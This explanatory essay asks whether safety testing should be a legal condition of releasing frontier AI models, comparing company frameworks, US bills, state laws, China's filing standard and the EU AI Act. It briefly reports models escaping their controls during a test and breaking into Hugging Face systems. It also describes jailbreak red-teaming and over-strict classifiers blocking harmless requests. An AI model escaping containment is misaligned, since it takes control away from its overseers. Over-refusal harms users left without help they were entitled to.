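# Whether Safety Testing Should Be a Legal Condition of Releasing AI Systems

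## Testing before release and who does it now

Pre-release safety testing is done to find out what harm an AI model could do, and how well the safeguards against that harm work, before people outside the company can use it. Most of this testing concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In most countries, no law makes release depend on the test results. The developer runs the tests, or invites someone else to run them, and then decides whether to release the model.

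Release means making a model, or a product built on it, available outside the company. The developer can do this through an online service or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Staff usually start using the model inside the company before release, and this internal use carries its own risks. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's models got past the controls around them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

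### From the end of training to release

Training gives a model skills that nobody specified individually, so someone has to test it to find out what it can do. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, went through a sequence of tests that is now fairly standard among the leading companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes that sequence. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found.

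Much of the effort goes into dangerous-capability tests. These measure what a model could help someone do without safeguards, so testers often want a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guardrails on a finished product can hide what the underlying model is able to do. Anthropic uses two thresholds in biology and chemistry. A model at CB-1 could give real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Fable 5.1 between the two thresholds and acknowledged some uncertainty about that placement.

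No single test produces a verdict like that. Three weeks later, Anthropic had to classify another model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to that model's *System Card* (2026), the company reviewed all the test results and concluded that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

Cybersecurity tests are more like an ordinary exam. In a typical task, the model receives software with a flaw and must write an exploit, code that turns the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Fable 5.1, scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Because Astra's ExploitBench score is perfect, that test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

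Developers also test whether a model could help build its successors faster. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work and found none in its internal measures.

Alignment tests look at what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do, when nobody has asked it for anything bad. For example, they check whether it slips past a security restriction to finish a job. OpenAI replays records of past work from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how a new model behaves in realistic situations, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" in the Fable 5.1 card, up from "very low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less sure, but it still released the model.

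In red-teaming, people or other AI models test a model by attacking it. They pose as a user with bad intentions and try rewording, role-play or persistence to get the model to produce something it should withhold. A trick that works is called a jailbreak. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that result depends on how thorough the search was as well as on the model.

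Red-teaming overlaps with the testing of safeguards, the measures that reduce harm from a model. They include refusal training, age checks, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Making a classifier stricter lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic chose strict safeguards when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Questions on some topics went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company conceded that some of those requests were harmless. It had reduced the false alarms by Fable 5.1, though the safeguards still triggered more readily than those on its Opus 5 model.

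The system card includes much of this, along with results unfavourable to the developer. In one set of tests, Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 as an agent on a computer without the commercial product's extra safeguards, and the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any in the comparison. Such a result informs the decision to release but does not settle it. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) revised its card for Astra at least twice in the month of release, once to note that it had updated some of the alignment tests and once to add a section on "dots", always-on agents that it had built on a model already in public use. Not every developer writes a card as full as these. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the adoption of such documents uneven and add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

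Developers often release more than one version of a model after testing. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. The company kept this arrangement for the next versions in November, with access by application, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI did something similar with Astra. In *Path to Astra*, it announced that it planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first and to more defenders afterwards. The Next Web (2026) reported that the general version refuses to write even demonstration exploits, and that business customers do not get it until an administrator switches it on.

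Once a developer has published a model's weights for download, it cannot recall them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without a safety classifier and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A good test result for a hosted service's safeguards is therefore very little evidence that the same model is safe as a download, and the main thing left to test is the model's capabilities.

### Who does the testing

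Developers do most pre-release testing, since they have the model first and can see all of it. Outside evaluators see less. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, from grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access, which gives a full view and lets the evaluator retrain the model. The time evaluators get before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

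A week gives evaluators little time to design tests for the particular model, find the bugs in them and run them again. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability. It can also lead them to exaggerate a danger. Companies often undertake these outside assessments without any legal duty to do so, which lets them largely set the terms.

The terms improved somewhat in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had usually brought in outsiders only shortly before release. In September it said it would also let them assess models during training, and by then Anthropic had announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would test its frontier models, 杨 reported in *OpenAI新举措* for a Chinese financial news site. In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first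 phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site workspace, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The access they got appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In the United States, the government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft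 and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers frequently give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the testing can happen in classified settings, which matters when it involves weapons or attacks too sensitive to describe in public. Carvao (2026) writes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI found vulnerabilities in its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies patched them. But the number 40 is hard to interpret, because NIST's announcement included no list of models and no findings. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", and nothing in the announcement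 lets CAISI hold a model back.

### The companies' own release rules

AI developers themselves wrote most of the rules that hold back their models. Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. These frameworks are company policies on catastrophic risk, centered on an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and if it can't, it should stop.

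OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the level it calls High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the next level, Critical, a model in cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach this level, as OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of release. Reaching it delayed Astra's release and changed the terms but did not prevent it, which is how OpenAI designed the rule to work.

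OpenAI tightened the procedure after the break-in at Hugging Face and described the new version in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model now passes through three stages: research in isolation, internal use by staff, and release. Internal use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's message channels and its source code. A safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards before each move to a new stage. Before release, OpenAI runs further alignment and safety tests, attacks the model again with an automated red-teaming system, and reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during internal use. The most capable models also go to outside testers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may withhold the release or stop training if the evidence falls short of the standard.

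As written, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already resembles a release condition, a rule that forbids release until the developer has met a stated requirement. But everyone who applies it belongs to the organisation that wants to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

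The company can also rewrite the rule. In August 2026 OpenAI called its safety rulebook outdated and began replacing it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). That month Anthropic updated two thresholds in its policy, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons, and listed the changes in its *Risk Report* (2026). Two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic also reduced the model's blocking of biology requests by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

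These changes may have had legitimate reasons. Anthropic was trying to stop blocking harmless questions, and it kept its restrictions on riskier work such as virology. OpenAI was tightening its controls. Companies also need to be able to revise their rules, because a fixed rule would soon be outdated in a field that changes this quickly. Still, the companies made these changes on their own authority, which means they could also weaken their rules within months of strengthening them.

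The frameworks' wording gives companies wide discretion even without a rewrite. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that combined the strongest practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" attached to steps as serious as pausing development, and often could not tell who had the final say. Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. The scores don't measure whether companies follow what they wrote. The frameworks have also started to acquire legal weight. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance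 Framework to align its practices with Californian and European rules, keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

A law forbidding release until a model has passed its tests would take the final decision away from the developer and make test results binding, which they mostly are not today. Some of the people closest to the matter support more limited measures. OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Carvao favours a law confined to a narrow class of frontier models, with fixed deadlines and a right of appeal, and warns that without such limits a safety review can turn into a licensing regime. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, fears that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Janet Vestal Kelly of the conservative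 advocacy group Alliance for a Better Future welcomed government vetting as a protection for children, jobs and the nation. They disagree about how much danger a binding rule would avert and how much useful technology it would delay, both of which depend on what the law would require.

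## What makes testing a condition of release

A release condition is a rule that a developer must meet some requirement before releasing a model. Many laws and bills on frontier AI deal with both testing and release but contain no such rule. Some require a developer to test a model, publish the results and let government experts examine the model, but then allow the developer to release it whatever the tests found.

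Four things determine whether a law contains a release condition and how strict the condition is: what triggers the rule, what the developer must show, who decides whether the developer has shown it, and what happens if nobody decides in time.

### The four questions

The trigger for a testing requirement has two parts: an event and a class of models. The event is usually the moment when outsiders can first use the model, though lawmakers can set it earlier, at internal use, or repeat it each time the model changes. American legal texts mostly define the class by the computing power used to train the model, often with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They tend to reserve the heavier duties for companies above a certain size.

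The developer may have to show very little, such as a completed form, or a great deal, such as proof that the model is safe enough. A requirement to run a test is different from a requirement to pass it. If the developer could legally release the model even after the worst possible test result, the law requires only that the test be run.

A public authority, a private assessor or the developer can decide whether a model may be released. A law can forbid dangerous releases but let the developer judge its own model, with a court reviewing that judgment later. Such a law still sets a release condition, but nobody outside the company applies it before release.

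The rule for missed deadlines can matter as much as the testing standard. Suppose an agency has 30 days to examine a model but is too short of staff to finish. If the law treats a missed deadline as approval, the developer can release a dangerous model unexamined (a false pass), whereas treating it as refusal can hold back a safe model (a false block).

Whether a law makes testing a condition of release depends on what a developer must do to comply. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Under it, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. This is formally a condition of release, and even of development, but the statement covers only the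 company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people. A developer can meet this requirement by filing the statement and paying a fee, even if its model has failed every safety test.

### From publishing results to needing permission

Disclosure is the most common duty in American frontier AI law. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified model. The report would include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which the developer used outside assessors. Developers could redact trade secrets and details that might endanger security. A developer would break the law by knowingly giving a false impression, but not by publishing an accurate report with alarming results at the same time as it released the model.

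The same bill contains a less obvious release condition. A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it uses test results to decide whether to deploy. Any firm promise in the framework would then bind the company. For example, if a developer promised not to release a model above a certain capability level without specific safeguards, releasing one without them would be a violation.

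The company would in effect write its own release condition, so a vague framework would produce a weak condition. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause, the kind of wording Stelling and colleagues criticised, keeps its promise even if it decides not to pause. The company could also rewrite the framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days afterwards. The bill directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks, but doesn't specify a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

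Compulsory evaluation by the government goes further. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal legislation from 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk of the finished system. It could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, and would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

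Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that an evaluator with no power to withhold permission is "not really a gate". That's slightly too dismissive. If Congress enacted the plan, a developer would have to wait for the evaluation or the deadline, which is a real but brief condition, though no test result, however bad, could extend the wait.

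Khan's criticism of the deadline is harder to answer. An overloaded CAISI would miss more deadlines, so the rule would bind least when CAISI was busiest. Khan reads the Obernolte–Trahan draft of early June as implying about $100 million a year for the work, and expects the shortage of experts, whom industry pays more, to be a bigger problem than the cost of computing. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The commentary also credits OpenAI's design with keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and the public, and accepts that publicity and later liability may be enough for most harms, though they can't undo a release that helps someone cause mass deaths.

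An access window gives officials a set period to look at the model. Senator Mark Warner has proposed 45 days' access. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Forty-five days would be a big improvement on the week or less that some outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But without the power to stop a release, an official who found something frightening on day 44 would have to persuade the company or find another law to use.

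Under an approval rule, a developer cannot release a model until an authority agrees. A veto is weaker, because the developer can release the model unless the authority objects. Khan describes a proposal Anthropic made eight days after OpenAI's plan appeared, for testing modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with a government power to block or reverse deployments that fail. In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models as part of a draft on developers' duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

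An emergency order puts the burden of finding a risk on the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, if the model contributed in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding.

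The secretary could issue such an order even just before a release, if the danger was already clear. A release condition puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't release until it has met that burden. With an emergency order the burden falls on the secretary, who may have little evidence about a new model that nobody in government has examined, and the developer can go ahead in the meantime. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which could alert the secretary to an imminent danger but could not block a release itself. A separate bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

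A ban differs from all of these because no evidence can lift it. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

### State laws

The two strongest American release conditions so far came from state legislatures, and neither is in force. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", record their tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have forbidden developers to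 make a model available if it still posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling such harm, so a bad enough test result would have made release illegal. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing official approval, and the state's attorney general could have taken them to court.

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act of 2025, but, as in California, the governor kept it from taking effect. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. They also brought the act close to SB 53, the narrower law that California had adopted in the meantime.

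SB 53, in force since January 2026, has three central duties. Developers must issue a report before or at release, publish a framework and follow it, and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act borrows much of its language from these duties. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, one of the developments that prompted the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI says the three state measures have common requirements, and presents a formal role for CAISI as a step beyond them.

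Congress could block this route. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill would displace. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside assessment or incident reporting. The section on outside assessment expressly covers any state rule that requires a developer to obtain approval "as a condition of, or in connection with" release, so the bill would clearly displace a state licensing scheme.

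A flat prohibition like the one in SB 1047 is a harder case, because it involves no outside assessor and isn't mainly about disclosure or reporting. A court might have to decide. States could still pass laws to protect minors from AI systems. The bill would also limit federal officials, including the president, who could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency order. An agency therefore could not create its own release condition on those grounds.

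### Bills in Congress

Of the bills introduced in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act ties testing to release most directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy advanced systems unless they take part and supply the information the department requests. Unlike OpenAI's plan, the bill would make cooperation a continuing condition of deployment, but it sets no score that a model must reach. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

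The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, one of the sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

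Trahan then summarized an updated FRONTIER Act in a 19 November press release carried by Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. Any House vote may therefore be on different wording from the July version.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for legislation in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before AI systems "are used or deployed" and ban the most dangerous ones outright. The group's summary doesn't specify a pass mark or an authority to judge the results, and a requirement without those would make testing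 mandatory without making release depend on the results. The group also notes that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release.

| Text | Status | What the developer must do or show before release | Who could stop a release | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Assess the model and leave no unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer; a court if the attorney general sued | Release goes ahead |
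| RAISE Act as first passed (New York) | Amended, prohibition removed | Leave no unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer; a court if the attorney general sued | Release goes ahead |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish a report by the time of release and follow its own framework | Nobody on test results alone, unless the framework forbids release | Release goes ahead |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in 2025 | Take part in a federal evaluation programme | The government, if the developer does not take part | No deadline for a verdict, since the model need not pass |
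| FRONTIER Act, July text | In House committee; update announced | Register, publish a report and follow its own framework | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Release goes ahead |
| OpenAI's plan | Proposal | Undergo a CAISI evaluation | Only the developer | Release goes ahead |

### What counts as a release, and as a new model

All of these texts depend on someone being able to tell when a release happens and whether the model is new. That was fairly easy when companies released a numbered model every year or so, but they now change models, safeguards and the products around them every few weeks.

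Internal use is the biggest gap. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available "to a third party", so a company could give a model to thousands of employees without triggering the report. The bill would still require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and would allow an emergency order to restrict that use. SB 1047 went further and applied its prohibition to a developer's own use of a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance.

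In a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories similarly urged senators in September to require independent evaluations. They argued that models need more examination before deployment "both internally and externally", and pointed to recent incidents of models escaping human oversight. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a condition on release would have come too late. A condition on internal use with an exception for evaluation, like California's, would probably have missed it as well. Somebody has to run a dangerous model to find out that it's dangerous, and containment rules like those Subramanyam wants to add deal with that period better than any release condition can.

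Updates raise the opposite worry, that a condition would apply too often. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report for a "substantial modification", which it defines as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is nearly circular, since a developer has to reassess a change if the change makes reassessment necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria, and until then each company's own framework would largely determine which changes count.

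The definition is also based on how a company deploys a model, not on what the model can do. More training might make a model much better at biology while the product stays the same. The developer would have to report if the result counted as a "new" model, but the bill doesn't define "new". A company can also change the risk without changing the model. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, the weights could have stayed the same. That looks like a significant change in deployment, but a release condition that required testing only the underlying model would miss it. OpenAI's plan avoids this problem, at least in principle, by having CAISI evaluate the deployed system with its safeguards. The plan also calls for clear thresholds for when later versions need another evaluation, but doesn't propose any.

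Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for some purpose, raises the question of who counts as the developer. A small firm may download a large model and adapt it for a few thousand dollars. Under SB 1047, the firm became responsible as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could be read as counting the original company's computing against the small firm, though the sponsors seem unlikely to have intended that. The bill's emergency orders are deliberately broad. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

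Giving a model a new tool can matter more than releasing a new version. A model that only answers questions can do limited damage by itself, but it can do more with a web browser, a payment account and permission to work overnight. For example, OpenAI built its always-on "dots" agents on a model already in public use. The FRONTIER Act lists "adding a new feature" among its examples of a substantial modification, so a launch like this could require a new report. If the law required approval instead of a report, a developer might have to wait for an official decision on every significant feature, or lawmakers would have to specify which features matter, such as the ability to act without supervision. Customers also add tools, and a company that connects an old model to its own systems has made something new that the original developer may not know about.

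Publishing weights is the one case where preventing harm depends almost entirely on acting beforehand. The FRONTIER Act treats it as a substantial modification, so a model that has been available as a hosted service would need a second report by the time its weights are released for download. After that, little in the bill would have much effect on the copies. An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. Khan notes a related gap in OpenAI's plan, where incident reporting relies on the developer seeing what happens, which the developer of an open model can't do. A late stop order can still prevent most of the harm from a hosted model, but for open weights a release condition is the last dependable chance to prevent it. Wrongly blocking an open release also does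 more harm than wrongly blocking a hosted one, since researchers and small companies lose a model that they could have studied and changed freely.

Staged previews, such as the vetted access to Mythos, make it hard to say when a model has been released. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving even one outside customer access counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that uses a preview to find security flaws in its own software is both testing the model and using it, and the developer would have a good reason to call that evaluation. If a deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer could postpone the public report, provided the government received it on time.

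OpenAI's plan triggers compulsory evaluation at "public release", which would exempt previews, and it expressly protects companies' freedom to share models with outside testers first. Some such freedom makes sense because judging a model requires outside evidence, which can't exist if no outsider may use the model before it passes. But a preview with 50,000 paying customers carries very different risks from one with 50 vetted testers, so an exemption would need a limit on numbers, purpose or time to stop a developer from running a full commercial release as a preview.

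## Release controls in China, the European Union and the United States

China has the most precise release condition now in force. Since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before offering the public there a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes ordinary chatbots.

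The company assesses its own service and submits the results, test questions and keyword lists to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there check the file and can try the service themselves before the national regulator issues a filing number. A public service can't lawfully open without this number, so the process works much like an approval, although Chinese law calls it filing rather than licensing. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to file. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the procedure evidently lets many products through, but it's unclear from this figure how many it delayed or changed.

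### China's pass mark

The numbers come from a national standard. TC260, a government technical committee on cybersecurity, published the first version in February 2024 as TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It defined a pass rate as the share of sampled answers that contain none of 31 listed risks. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so its figures apply mainly through the filing procedure, which the standard's introduction lists among the uses it supports.

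A company preparing for the assessment builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update monthly. The questions must cover all 31 risks in every language and medium the service offers. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people grade the answers. They also use keyword lists and classifiers to grade answers to at least 1,000 questions automatically. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. Only the model's output before any further processing counts, so a company can't use an output filter to improve the result.

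Two smaller tests deal with refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it ought to answer, which must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't safely train its chatbot to refuse every question about Chinese politics.

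The samples are big enough to estimate an average fairly well. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% would reach 90% on 1,000 questions only about 3% of the time. A test with 300 questions is less precise, and a model whose true refusal rate is 93% on questions it should refuse would pass about 10% of the time.

A model can pass the standard while failing completely on one kind of harm, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. Only 20 of the 2,000 questions must concern endangering someone's physical or mental health. A model that answered all 20 dangerously would lose about one percentage point, and the refusal tests don't have to cover that risk at all. Allowing 100 bad answers in 1,000 also makes more sense for insults or false claims than for a harm that a single answer could cause.

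The list shows what the Chinese authorities were worried about. Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values". The first of these is incitement to subvert state power, and the others include separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

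None of the 31 mentions help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or loss of human control over a model. An assessor could perhaps treat a weapon recipe as a danger to national security, or as content that some other law prohibits. But under the standard, assessors grade a model's answers and don't test its capabilities. A model that could do the work of a team of weapons scientists might score 100% if the question bank had no questions about weapons.

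After an important update, the company must organise another in-house safety assessment. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and often release new models. Some of those developers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

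### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act places a more formal condition on releasing a program that ranks job applicants than on releasing the frontier model it is built on. The Act classes the program as a high-risk system, along with AI for credit scoring, exam marking and many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, in many cases, registers the system in an EU database. The provider must repeat the assessment if the system changes substantially.

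Selling a system without these steps is illegal, so they are a legal condition of release. But for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products like medical devices, which often needed outside certification before the Act.

Companies don't have to comply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postponed them.

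The rules for general-purpose models began to apply earlier, on 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (partly by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless they carry systemic risk. The Act itself doesn't specify a test result that would keep a model off the market, and developers don't need an official's approval to release one.

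A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of that gap. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Under the safety chapter, the developer decides in advance what level of each systemic risk it would accept. It then tests the model, allows a margin for error and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must withhold or restrict the model until it has added safeguards and a new assessment finds the risk acceptable. By the time of release, it must send a report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

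The European approach goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which would hold a company to its own framework without requiring a limit that no model may exceed. A signatory in Europe must set such a limit. But it chooses the limit itself, so the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks could reappear, though a regulator now reads what the company writes and can dispute it.

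The Commission gained the power to act on such disputes on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers mostly apply to models already in use, so they are of little help once a model's weights have been openly released. The Commission has had them for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how strictly it will enforce the rules.

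### The June order in the United States

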